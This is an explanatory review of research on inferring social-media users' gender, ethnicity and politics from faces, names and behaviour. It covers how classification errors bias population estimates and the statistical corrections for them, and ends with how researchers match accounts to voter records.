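Most classifiers return "male" or "female", and papers call the result "sex" or "gender" almost interchangeably. The classifier estimates which of the two categories a person's appearance suggests, since a photograph shows neither their chromosomes nor their gender identity. Of the ten commercial services that Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) examined, only Clarifai made this explicit, by calling its output "gender appearance" and the two values "masculine" and "feminine".

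Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, read 58 papers from the research field that builds software to infer gender. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two categories, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable, and 60.3% treated it as physical. Keyes also read 12 studies that applied the software, almost all of them to social networks. None mentioned transgender people or discussed how the software defined gender. Those studies mostly examined social differences, such as what men and women post, but the software classified people by physical ones. Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira later asked whether researchers who develop these algorithms consider trans and non-binary people.

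Scheuerman and colleagues measured the effect. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photos whose owners had tagged them with one of seven gender hashtags, 350 for each, and submitted them to four services. The share that each service labelled correctly (its sensitivity for that group) was as follows:

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
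| #man | 95% | 98% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| #transwoman | 91% | 77% | 94% | 87% | 87% |
| #transman | 62% | 76% | 71% | 73% | 71% |

For the other three hashtags, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender, the figure is zero because no service could return a correct answer. One genderqueer user told readers in a caption not to use "girl" or "she", but every service labelled that user female.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary profile pictures, because the team kept only clear photos with one face at least three-quarters visible and discarded those that filters had visibly altered. But people who post under #transman are not typical of all trans men, and some may choose photos that document a transition. The study also doesn't show how Face++ labels trans users. The team left that service out because the company reserved the right to use submitted photos for its own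 research.

A higher confidence threshold wouldn't necessarily remove these errors. Clarifai labelled a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket as male, with a score of 0.951. A low score doesn't identify the people whom neither label fits, because it might also result from a blurred photo or an androgynous appearance.

Inferring gender from names works better than inferring it from faces for some transgender people. In Lockhart and colleagues' study of academics, the most popular name tool, genderize.io, mislabelled 8% of trans men, while photo services mislabelled about 30% of trans men in a sample of Instagram users. The two samples are very different, but a person can choose a name that matches their gender more easily than they can change their face. Name tools fail non-binary people as completely as photo services do. Non-binary scholars made up less than 1% of the academics surveyed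 but, by the study's figures, accounted for about one in six of genderize.io's errors.

Keyes argues that the small number of trans and non-binary people does not make the errors acceptable, because an error rate concentrated on one population is "not just an error rate: it is discrimination", and because trans people already face the same mistake in many other settings. Lockhart and colleagues add that people consider misgendering (assigning someone a gender that is not theirs) more harmful when an algorithm does it than when a person does.

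How much mislabelling matters depends on how the labels are used. If a study reports that 55% of the accounts using a hashtag belong to women, mislabelling 1% of users changes the figure by at most about a point, and the users don't learn how they were labelled. If the researcher publishes the labels, or someone uses them to decide who sees an advert, a user may encounter the mistake directly. A binary classifier is useless for research on trans or non-binary users, however accurate it is on average, because its output doesn't distinguish them from other users.

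### Ethnic categories that change with the dataset

Ethnic categories vary even between studies that use the same software. Face++ had a separate category for people of Indian descent in Kosinski's study of politics and faces, but not in the Twitter studies. A category can also disappear because of the training data, as the one for Asian users did in the Trump and Clinton study. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, by Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, examines image databases because the data available for training and testing determine what a face-analysis system can do.

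Name tools have the same problem. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of co-authorship among computer scientists, used five tools to infer race and had to match their categories to its own by hand, deciding each time which people to group together. Pipal and colleagues scored four categories, so when a language model answered "Middle Eastern", they counted the voter as unlabelled. Their sample also included 2,000 voters who had chosen a category outside those four, of whom 26% were American Indian and 14% multiracial. The main accuracy figures leave these voters out because the tools could not return a correct answer for them.

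Ethnicity labels can also fail when a classifier is used in another country. "Hispanic" describes a minority in the United States, but a classifier trained on American labels could assign it to most account holders in Madrid. Lockhart and colleagues surveyed authors around the world using American categories. Of the respondents, 2.9% declined to answer the ethnicity question and 5.9% wrote their own description. The error rates for ethnicity therefore cover only the 91% who chose an American category, and the people left out are probably among the hardest to classify.

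### Who receives the errors

Lockhart and colleagues emailed 139,882 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication, and compared how 19,924 respondents described themselves with the output of four gender tools and four race tools. Genderize.io got the gender of 4.6% of respondents wrong. It was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men, which implies errors for roughly 6.5% of women and 2% of men. The error rate was 13% for Chinese men and 43% for Chinese women.

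The best tool for inferring race, predictrace, misclassified 14% of respondents. Its error rate was below 10% for white, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars, but between 55% and 80% for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars, even under the generous scoring rule. Many Filipinos have Spanish surnames, which probably explains some of the errors for that group. Black and white Americans also share many surnames because of slavery. Marriage adds to the problem, as 15% of the women whose race the tool got wrong had published under another surname, compared with 7% of the men.

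Better software can't fix much of this, because Chinese names can lose the information about gender when they are written in Latin letters. 张伟 is usually a man's name and 张薇 a woman's, but both become "Zhang, Wei" in an English-language database. Pipal and colleagues tested gender tools on 10,000 Chinese names in Latin letters, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. They calculated that even a tool that always chose the more common gender for each name would be wrong about 20% of the people with those names. For the most ambiguous names, every tool they tested was right 51% to 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

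Raising the confidence threshold can exclude some groups disproportionately. According to *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021), typical names are more informative for some groups than for others, so more members of those groups pass the threshold, and people who fall below it are dropped from the data.

Language models can exclude people in a similar way by declining to answer. In Pipal and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the race of only half the voters, and 89% of those labels were correct. It refused to label 21% of the voters and returned "Unknown" for 29%, and the "Unknown" results fell disproportionately on older Black voters. The voters Haiku labelled were the easier half, and an older type of tool, trained on voter files, got 90% of them right.

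For faces, the best-known evidence is the Gender Shades audit, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender-classification services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in May 2017. They had a dermatologist classify skin types in photographs of members of parliament, which avoided relying on changing definitions of ethnicity. All three services did worst on women with darker skin. Error rates for the best and worst of four groups (men and women with lighter or darker skin) differed by 34 percentage points for IBM and Face++ and 21 for Microsoft.

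The companies released new versions within about seven months. When auditors repeated the test in August 2018, the gap had fallen to 17 points for IBM, 4 for Face++ and 2 for Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not included, misclassified 31% and 23% of women with darker skin, respectively.

The error rates in Gender Shades apply to the particular versions of the software it tested, though they are often cited as if they applied to software in general. They are relevant to research from the same period. Messias and colleagues collected their pictures in December 2016 and published in 2017, so they probably used a version of Face++ close to the one that mislabelled at least a third of darker-skinned women in the audit. The labels for Black women in their study of follower counts therefore need particular caution.

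For *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019), Pew Research Center trained more than 2,000 models to examine where such gaps come from. It built eight training sets of the same size, each with equal numbers of men and women. Seven sets each came from a different collection of photos, and the eighth mixed all seven collections. The model trained on the mixture was right 87% of the time and the others 74% to 82%, but the test set mixed the same collections, which favoured the mixed model. Every model was more accurate for one gender than the other, and six of the eight were more accurate for men, despite the balanced training sets. Pew could not fully explain why some models did better on men and others on women. It also warned that an overall accuracy of 76% could conceal an accuracy of 60% for women and 93% for men.

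More recent models make fewer errors on clear pictures. In Elobaid (2026), *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the sex of 94.2% of women and 99.2% of men in one set of images. With 120 people in each group, that is seven errors for women and one for men, too few to be sure the difference is real. Google's smaller Gemma 3n did slightly better on women than on men. The gaps for age were much wider. The three open models guessed the age of people over 70 to within five years only 8% to 32% of the time.

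Tests of this kind may miss the users most at risk. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) checked widely used face datasets, including some built to test fairness, against a scale of ten skin tones and found that none had a substantial share of the five darkest. The shares are estimates from the paper's own classifier. But a dataset with hardly any very dark-skinned faces cannot be used to measure how well software labels them.

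### Pictures of somebody else

All these error rates assume that the picture shows the account's owner. Jung and colleagues found that some users instead post pictures of groups, fictional characters or celebrities. Those users are not necessarily trying to mislead anyone, and viewers can often recognize such pictures. Fake profiles are harder to detect because their creators want viewers to believe that the picture shows the owner.

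In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran accounts that posed as Black American activists. A classifier or human annotator that labelled such an account "Black" would have reproduced the deception. A study of how Black Americans discussed the election should have excluded these accounts, but the label would be right for a study of how other users respond to people they believe to be Black, because the replies were real.

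Operators of fake accounts once had to steal photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could sometimes trace. Image generators now produce portraits of people who don't exist, so a search finds no original. Early generators usually placed the eyes at the same point in every picture, which made the fakes fairly easy to find in bulk. Newer ones can vary the pose, background and lighting. Generated portraits tend to show one clear face, so a study that discards accounts without a detectable face may keep a larger share of the fake accounts than of the real ones.

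Models can also score highly on fake profiles if those profiles are consistent. In Alizadeh and colleagues' test, the best models inferred gender correctly for 93% of the invented accounts, where "correctly" meant matching the character the researchers had made up. A high score therefore does not prove that each profile belongs to a real person.

Fake accounts often gather around particular topics, where they can distort estimates of users' sex or ethnicity. A few fakes scattered across a platform would hardly affect such estimates. Suppose half the real users of a hashtag are women, 40% of the accounts using it are fake, and 80% of the fakes show a woman's face. Even if every photo were labelled correctly, 62% of the accounts would appear to belong to women. Removing suspected fakes before the analysis helps, but detection tools make mistakes. Real users' pictures can also be partly fake,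 because many people post portraits that AI has made younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned.

### Asking people instead

The most direct alternative is to ask people. Lockhart and colleagues sent each author up to three emails and got an answer from 14%. They discarded 16 abusive or mocking replies, such as one person's claim to be an "Apache helicopter". People who answer may be more interested in the subject or more comfortable with the categories than those who don't. This affects estimates of a group's size more than error rates within the group. Chinese women who answered a survey probably have names much like those of Chinese women who ignored it, but Chinese women's share of the answers may differ from their share of the authors emailed.

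Checking a classifier separately for each group takes many self-reported answers. To measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within five percentage points, a researcher needs about 250 members of the group. If the group makes up 5% of users, a random sample must yield about 5,000 answers, and at a 14% response rate the researcher would have to contact about 35,000 people. Most studies have far fewer answers, which is why they report one accuracy figure for everyone. Yet *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* argues that researchers cannot reasonably bound the error in a new setting without self-reported data.

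Researchers can also take labels from biographies, where users who write "mother of two" or "he/him" have described themselves, without having to contact anyone. One of the studies that Keyes reviewed used such words to check face software on Twitter. The software's label matched the biography for 82% of 2,433 users who had used a female term and 86% of 2,033 who had used a male one. But the terms were mostly family roles, such as "wife" and "father", so married people and parents were over-represented. People who list pronouns are probably younger and further to the left than average. A search for "husband" and "wife" will find few non-binary users, but adding "they/them" or "nonbinary" will find some of them. Self-description is one of the few ways they can appear in large datasets. Instagram had about 2.8 million posts under #nonbinary when Scheuerman and colleagues collected their photos.

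Survey-linked accounts combine a person's own answers with their activity on the platform. Survey companies ask respondents for their usernames, as in the studies by Alizadeh and colleagues and by Pagan and colleagues. Fake accounts are rare in such samples, and respondents can report both their self-identified ethnicity and the ethnicity that strangers usually assume. But people who share a username have probably thought about what is on their account, and those who post anonymously, or post things they wouldn't want linked to their name, are likely to refuse.

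Matching accounts to voter records doesn't require users' cooperation, but it works only for people who use their real names and have registered to vote. It also excludes children, most non-citizens and people in most other countries.

### Whether a crude label is better than none

Cesare and colleagues' case for inferring traits in public health also applies to research on inequality. Without inferred labels, researchers could not compare the follower counts of men and women across a million accounts, and refusing to classify people does not make the platform treat them equally. On this view, a label that is right nine times out of ten is much better than treating all users as the same.

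Lockhart and colleagues, one of whom has previously used name tools, partly accept this. They recommend using the tools for aggregate figures, for groups on which they are accurate, and for questions about how others see people. They also recommend "critical refusal" where the inference has no theoretical or ethical justification. They note that researchers rarely try to infer disability or sexuality from names, even when the information would be useful. They think gender and ethnicity seem different mainly because people overestimate how well they can be inferred from names.

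Crude labels are easiest to justify for classifying people as male or female when names and faces are clear and come from countries where the software works well, because an error rate of a few per cent would not hide a large gap between groups. They are much harder to justify for ethnicity. If a tool misses more than half of Black scholars, a comparison of Black and white scholars includes only a minority of the Black scholars, selected by surname. The researcher may then learn more from a survey of a few hundred people.

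The argument for binary labels fails for non-binary users, because such labels give no information about them. Ignoring gender would hide these users just as much, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either approach. Researchers can at least write "accounts labelled female" instead of "women", and say which users the software could not have labelled correctly.

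## How classification errors change population results

Classification errors cancel out only when the classifier wrongly adds as many people to a group as it misses, and that depends on the size of the group as well as on the quality of the software. Labelling ten times as many users makes the result more precise but does not remove the bias, which comes from the classifier rather than from sampling.

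### From the true share to the reported share

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a platform's users belong to some group. The share she reports depends on three numbers. The base rate, p, is the group's true share. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of members whom the classifier labels as members. Specificity, Sp, is the share of non-members whom it labels as non-members. The reported share, q, is:

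q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The term Se·p is the members the classifier finds, and (1 − Sp)(1 − p) is the non-members it labels as members by mistake.

If a group makes up 10% of a million users, a classifier with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity finds 85,000 of the 100,000 members and misses 15,000. It also wrongly adds 5% of the 900,000 other users, or 45,000 people. A study using these labels would report 130,000 members, or 13% of users, but only about 65% of those people would belong to the group.

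The usual margin of error for 13% of a million users is 0.07 percentage points, so the researcher would report a share between 12.9% and 13.1% when the true share is 10%. A sample of 1,000 users would also be off by three points on average, but its margin of about two points would at least make the figure look uncertain.

This classifier gives the right label to 94% of users, which sounds good until one notices that a program that labelled nobody a member would be right 90% of the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the results for groups of other sizes are:

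| True share | Reported share | Labelled members who are members |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 15% |
| 10% | 13% | 65% |
| 25% | 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 45% | 94% |

When a group's true share is 25%, the classifier misses 37,500 members and wrongly adds 37,500 other people, so the reported share is right although 75,000 labels are wrong. The classifier overstates the share of groups smaller than this and understates the share of larger ones.

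Base rates may explain why Face++ classified 18% of the users in Messias and colleagues' study as Asian. If 6% of those users were Asian American and Face++ classified 90% of that group correctly, it would have reached 18% by mislabelling about 13% of the other users as Asian.

A researcher who knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true share:

p = (q − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

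In the example, this gives (0.13 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.10, the right answer. Statisticians still cite a correction of this kind from a 1970 paper by Levy and Kass on screening people for bacteria in their urine.

The formula divides by zero when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The classifier then labels members and non-members as members at the same rate, so its output contains no information about membership. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the estimate.

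Even with a good classifier, the corrected share depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the researcher assumed a specificity of 93% instead of 95%, she would get 7.7%, and if she assumed 97%, she would get 12.2%. A test on 500 non-members leaves the specificity uncertain by about two points either way, and a specificity measured on clear photographs or in another country could be off by much more. If a study with this classifier found an uncorrected share of 4%, the corrected share would be below zero, which means that the assumed error rates are wrong for those users.

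Error rates also differ between groups, as the previous section showed, so one pair of rates may be accurate for the whole sample but not for its young or Spanish-speaking users. The formula also doesn't identify which users have the wrong label, so it can correct the estimated size of each group but not a comparison of what the groups wrote.

### What happens to differences between groups

Most studies compare groups, and random errors make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 50% of the group's members and 30% of everyone else support some policy, a gap of 20 points. The 130,000 users labelled as members consist of 85,000 members and 45,000 others, so 43% of them support it. The remaining users include 15,000 missed members, which raises their support only slightly above 30%. The study therefore finds a gap of about 13 points.

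With the same classifier, a 20-point gap would shrink to 3 points if the group made up 1% of users and to 16 points if it made up half. When a group is small, even a modest error rate among everyone else can mean that most of the people assigned to it don't belong there.

Errors also matter when the inferred trait is the outcome, as in a study of whether more men than women are Republicans. They multiply the gap by Se + Sp − 1, so a 20-point gap becomes 16 points. If the researcher infers both traits with the accuracy assumed here, and the errors are independent, the gap falls to about 10 points.

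TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that random errors shrink gaps in a linear regression with one explanatory variable, but can push an estimate away from zero in a logistic regression or one with several explanatory variables. Researchers often treat random errors as safe because they assume such errors can hide a finding but not invent one. Hiding a real gap can also mislead. The Trump and Clinton study concluded that women were no more drawn to Clinton's account than to Trump's, but mislabelled pictures would have made any real difference look smaller.

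Errors distort results most when they are related to the outcome. Suppose now that half of members and half of non-members support the policy, so there is no gap. The classifier wrongly labels 8% of the non-members who support the policy as members, but only 2% of those who don't. Its sensitivity is still 85% and its specificity still 95%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. The 45,000 people it wrongly adds are now 36,000 supporters and 9,000 others. As a result, 60% of labelled members support the policy, compared with 48% of everyone else, and the study reports a 12-point gap that does not exist.

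The same errors can reverse a real gap. If only 40% of members supported the policy, compared with 50% of everyone else, the study would estimate support at 54% among members and 48% among everyone else.

Errors like these arise easily on social media because classifiers often infer a trait from the same behaviour the researcher wants to study. For example, M3 associates certain sports with men, so a study that used it to compare men's and women's interest in football would count some female fans as men and exaggerate the difference.

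TeBlunthuis and colleagues show the effect in real data with Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. On 448,000 comments from news sites that people had already rated, it was 92% accurate, but it was slightly more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. In Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic. That relationship disappeared when the team used the human ratings instead. In a separate simulation, they made a classifier's errors depend on the outcome, and the estimated effect of the inferred variable had the wrong sign.

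Errors that average zero across a population can still distort the estimated gap between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines the use of language models in place of survey respondents, gives a short proof. Suppose a model's answers are too high by δ/2 for one political group and too low by δ/2 for another group of the same size. The errors average zero, but the estimated gap between the groups is off by δ. For example, if the model overstates the generosity of one party's voters by two points and understates that of the other's by two points, the estimated gap is off by four points.

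### Circular measurement

Some studies use the same behaviour twice, to infer a trait and then to measure what people with that trait do. For example, a researcher might label users as left-wing or right-wing from the accounts they follow, then report that left-wing users mostly follow left-wing accounts.

Using the same follows to infer users' politics and to measure political segregation can show segregation where there is none. Suppose each user follows five political accounts, tossing a coin each time to choose between a Democrat and a Republican. A researcher then labels each user by the majority of the five. Some users split 3–2, some 4–1 and a few 5–0, so on average 69% of a user's follows are on the side the researcher assigned. The researcher would wrongly conclude that users prefer their own side.

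Separating the data solves this part of the problem. If the researcher labelled each user from three of the follows and measured segregation with the other two, she would find 50%, the correct answer. Barberá left tweets out of his party classifier for the same reason. But such a method still can't label users who follow no political accounts, so they remain missing from the results.

Quintana-Mathé and colleagues argue that both problems affect much of the research on political division on Twitter, because researchers infer partisanship from users' behavior there. They took party labels from voter records instead, which avoids circular measurement, and found a modest preference for following one's own party.

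### Differences in activity that look like differences in opinion

Even when every label is correct, a study can find a false difference between groups that use a platform differently. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men on a platform support a policy. Men post four messages each about it, whatever their view. Women who support it post six each, and women who oppose it post two. Then 75% of women's messages are favourable and only 50% of men's are, so a study that counts messages finds a gap of 25 points between two groups that support the policy equally.

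Counting each user once would remove the gap, but only among users who post about the subject. Most of Barberá's panel never posted any of the keywords he used to track political issues, and a person who writes nothing about a policy may have strong views on it.

Twitter habits differ between demographic groups, at least as classifiers infer those groups. In *How Does Twitter User Behavior Vary Across Demographic Groups?*, Wood-Doughty, Smith and colleagues (2017) sampled a million Twitter users, inferred their gender and ethnicity using several classifiers, and downloaded up to 200 recent tweets from each. Retweets made up 48% of tweets from users labelled female and 43% of those from users labelled male. A study that treats every retweet as the user's own opinion would therefore measure something slightly different for women and for men.

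A few very active accounts can also shape a group's average. Users labelled white posted a mean of 806 tweets a month and those labelled Hispanic 481, but the medians were almost the same, at 205 and 204. The gap in the means therefore came from a minority who posted a great deal.

Users who reveal more about themselves are easier to classify. Wood-Doughty and colleagues used four gender classifiers, and all four agreed on only 2% of users. Of these users, 18.6% had shared the location of at least one tweet, compared with 7.9% of all users, and 99% had a custom profile picture. A researcher who keeps only the most confident labels therefore studies more open users, and may mistake their openness for a feature of the demographic group. The team could not say how accurate their classifiers were, so some of the differences they found between groups may come from labelling errors.

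In follow networks, differences in popularity can look like political preference. In the voter-file network, Democrats had an average of 20.4 followers each and Republicans 12.7. Before Quintana-Mathé and colleagues adjusted for this and for how many people each group followed, a follow between two Democrats seemed 2.23 times as likely as one between people of different affiliations, and a follow between two Republicans only 1.45 times as likely. After the adjustment, the figures were 2.10 and 1.61. Part of the apparent difference in loyalty was due to Democrats having more followers overall.

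### Weighting users to match the population

Post-stratification weights the average opinion in each group, for example women in their thirties, by that group's share of the population:

estimate = Σ (N_g / N) · ȳ_g

Here N_g is the census count of people in group g, N is the total population, and ȳ_g is the average opinion among users in group g.

Wang and colleagues built M3 for this purpose and tested it on Twitter users in Europe. They inferred the age and gender of 3.2 million users who had posted between September 2015 and January 2016, and used each user's social connections to estimate where they lived. They then assigned the users to statistical regions, roughly the size of local districts, in 30 countries.

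The team used regression to estimate each group's inclusion probability, the chance that a person of a given age and gender is on Twitter. If 5% of women in their twenties are in the sample, each of them represents 20 women. The regression estimated the weights that best converted the number of Twitter users of each type in a region into the region's census population. The weights could differ by country because Twitter was more popular in some countries than in others.

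To test the weights, the researchers hid one region at a time and predicted its population from its Twitter users. Without age or gender, the predictions were off by an average of 88% of the true population. Adding either trait cut the error to about 60%, and adding both cut it to 54%. The best version, which also used logarithms and learned from census counts for each combination of age and gender, had an error of 33%. The researchers could not fully separate the benefit of the extra data from that of the change of scale. When they hid a whole country, the error rose to 81%, so the weights don't transfer well to a country without census figures.

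The weights improve estimates of how many people live in a region, but the census already records that number. The team did not test whether they improve estimates of opinion. That would also require the Twitter users in each group to think like the people in the group who are not on Twitter. A 70-year-old woman who tweets about politics, for example, may have little in common with most women her age.

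Label errors also make weighting less effective at correcting bias. Suppose a population is half young and half old, and 60% of the young and 40% of the old support a policy, so overall support is 50%. The platform's users are 80% young, which gives a raw estimate of 56%. With correct ages, post-stratification brings this back to 50%. But if the classifier mislabels 20% of each age group, half of the users labelled old are young. Support is then 50% among those labelled old and 59% among those labelled young, and the weighted estimate is 54%. The labelled ages match the census exactly after weighting, but only about a quarter of the bias has been removed.

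M3's errors could realistically distort estimates of opinion by age group, because age was the trait it inferred least well. When M3 puts someone in the wrong group, that person's opinions are counted there too. Its population counts are less affected, because a regression fitted to M3's labels also adjusts for mistakes that M3 makes consistently.

### Correcting with a small labelled sample

The most reliable corrections start with correct labels for a small random sample of users. The researcher compares these with the classifier's labels, estimates the effect of the errors, and removes that effect from the result for the whole dataset.

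Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. Following the political scientists Knox, Lucas and Cho, whose *Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies* appeared in 2022, they treat measurement error as an unknown mismatch between correct and automated labels that varies from case to case. Their method replaces each label with a corrected value:

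Ỹ = ĝ + (R/π)(Y − ĝ)

Here ĝ is the predicted label, Y is the correct one, and π is the chance that the researcher checks this case. R is 1 if she checks it and 0 if not. An unchecked case keeps its predicted label. In a checked case, the formula adds the error, Y − ĝ, multiplied by 1/π so that it also represents the errors in unchecked cases.

In the earlier example, a researcher might check 1,000 of the million users. She would expect to find about 15 missed members and 45 people wrongly added, a net excess of 30, or three percentage points. Subtracting that from the classifier's 13% gives 10%. The margin of error is about 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 if she had used only the 1,000 checked users. The million automated labels therefore improve precision only about as much as checking 500 more users would, so most of the precision comes from the checked sample.

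Without a correction, the margin of error is misleading even when the labels are good. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but in a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which 90% of the labels were right, it did so only 40% of the time. They then tested their correction on 18 sets of real documents, 17 of them with 100 correct labels each. In a set about misinformation, a language model had labelled 78% of the texts correctly. The uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation was off by nine percentage points on average, and the intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With the correction, the average error was close to zero and the intervals contained the true share 96% of the time.

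The method works however biased the classifier is, provided the researcher chose the checked cases at random with a known probability. This is easy with documents but hard with people, because they may not respond. A researcher can draw 1,000 users at random, but if only 14% answer, as in the survey of academics by Lockhart and colleagues, the chance of getting a correct label from a given user depends on that user and is no longer known. Asking annotators to label the pictures avoids the refusals, but it corrects the results towards how users look, not how they describe themselves. The 2023 version of the method also covers only inferred outcomes, while studies of users often infer the groups they compare.

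Prediction-powered inference rests on the same idea. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that it gives valid confidence intervals for averages and regression coefficients without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. However, poor predictions can still make the estimate less precise. If specificity in the example were 90% instead of 95%, the corrected estimate would have a slightly wider margin than an estimate from the 1,000 checked users alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the predictions less weight when they are poor. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns against using the same cases to train the model and to correct it, because a model does unusually well on cases it has already seen. Its errors then look smaller than they are, and the intervals come out too narrow.

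TeBlunthuis and colleagues use another method, which also works when the inferred trait defines the groups. They use a statistical model of how often the classifier gives each label, depending on the true trait and the outcome. When a user's true trait is unknown, the calculation considers every possible value and weights each by its probability. They compared this method with three existing corrections in simulations with 100 to 400 correct labels and classifiers that were right only 72% to 74% of the time. Only theirs worked in all four situations they tested, with random or systematic errors in either an explanatory variable or the outcome. The method requires the researcher to describe the errors with a suitable model, and the team acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much a wrong model would matter.

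TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021. Of these, 85% reported measures of accuracy such as precision and recall, but only one corrected its results for classification errors.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) offers a method for researchers who can't get correct labels. It combines three or more imperfect labels for each case, for example from different language models, and estimates their error rates from the pattern of agreement. The labels' errors must be independent once the method has accounted for the true label and for measurable features such as the difficulty of a text. This assumption may fail for profile pictures. If a filter lightens someone's skin, three face classifiers may all make the same mistake, which would make them appear more accurate than they are. The paper provides statistical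 checks for such shared errors, and the checks are stronger with more than three labels.

### Errors in labels from language models

Language models have made these problems more common because anyone can now label a large dataset in an afternoon, try several models and instructions, and keep the result they like. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of each instruction, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the models' labels and once with human ones.

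The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest did so for about half. The most common error was missing a real difference. Depending on the model, the labels also produced a significant difference in the wrong direction for 4% to 16% of the hypotheses where a real difference existed. For some models, the error rate in tasks such as classifying ideology was above 65%. Results close to the usual significance threshold were the least reliable.

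For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and instruction produced a significant one, so a researcher who wanted to find a difference could nearly always do so. The study recommends that researchers commit to a model and an instruction before seeing the results, and report every combination they try. The models tested are now old and better ones would presumably make fewer mistakes, but this may not remove the risk of wrong conclusions, because label accuracy explained only a small part of it.

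Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, while mixing human and model labels without a correction gave 30% to 40%. Design-based supervised learning, a correction method, also brought false positives down to the expected level, but it and a similar method raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. A small set of correct labels can't support a confident conclusion about a small difference, and the correction makes that uncertainty visible.

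*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that corrections for classification errors are more efficient when researchers keep the probability the model gave to each label, not just the most probable label. A user whom the model rates 51% likely to be a Republican then counts differently from one it rates 99% likely.

The usual accuracy check can miss errors that distort population results. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a small language model to find the remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings, then compared their pay with that of other jobs. A researcher would normally check the labels by reading some of the postings labelled remote and counting how many are. Most were, so the check would have found few errors. But the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it found. It tended to detect remote work mentioned at the top of a short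 posting and miss a single mention in a long one, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs.

As a result, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable non-remote jobs, but the corrected figure was about 15%. Farahat resampled the data 200 times, and the uncorrected 95% interval never contained the corrected value. About two-thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. Errors in inferring users' traits could cause the same kind of bias. Checking only the users whom software labelled Hispanic would not reveal whether the Hispanic users it missed vote differently.

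Farahat recommends checking a random sample of both the records the model labelled and those it didn't. If the correct labels come from a separate source, as when researchers test a name classifier on a voter register, the check can't show whether the errors are related to the outcome, so the correction has to assume they aren't. Whoever checks the labels shouldn't see the outcome. In one test, which was too small to be conclusive, a reader's judgements of which jobs were remote tracked pay about three times as closely when the reader could see the salaries as when they were hidden. An annotator who can see a user's political posts while deciding the user's ethnicity could be influenced in the same way.

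## Finding the person behind the account

A researcher who wants to check inferred traits against official records first has to work out which registered voter owns which account. The same kind of reasoning can identify people nobody meant to identify, even after the researcher has deleted every name from the dataset. Researchers call this re-identification.

### Matching accounts to voter records

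American voter files generally list each registered person's name, home address and voting history, and in some states also sex, race and party. Barberá matched the files of 15 states to Twitter accounts, using the name on each profile and the county given by the coordinates in the person's tweets. He accepted a match only if the first name, last name, county and state belonged to exactly one account and one voter, and he used zip codes to separate people who shared a name within a county. Of 1.76 million Twitter users in those states, he matched 233,132, or 13.2%.

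A match links the whole voter record to the account. Because the record includes a home address, Barberá could look up the estimated market value of each person's home, which he used as a rough measure of income.

Quintana-Mathé and colleagues used a larger panel. Its builders started from 10% samples of all tweets posted between January 2014 and March 2017 and kept the profiles that had an identifiable name and a US location. They compared these with voter records collected by the data company TargetSmart, and linked a voter to an account when only one Twitter user had that name in the voter's city or state. This gave them 1,643,182 matched voters. Between September 2020 and January 2021, the team could still retrieve the follow lists of 1,216,842 of them. The other accounts had been deleted, suspended or made private, or followed nobody. Dropping people with no connection to anyone else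 in the panel left the network of just over a million users described earlier.

Matching by name favours people with unusual names. A city may have a dozen Maria Garcias on Twitter, and the rule leaves out all of them. Barberá thought that members of minority groups might be matched more often, because their names are less common. But the larger panel has too few Hispanic and Asian users and too many white ones. Shared surnames and gaps in the voter files may be part of the reason. Hughes, McCabe and colleagues (2021) found in *Using Administrative Records and Survey Data to Construct Samples of Tweeters* that the panel otherwise looks much like survey samples of US voters on Twitter.

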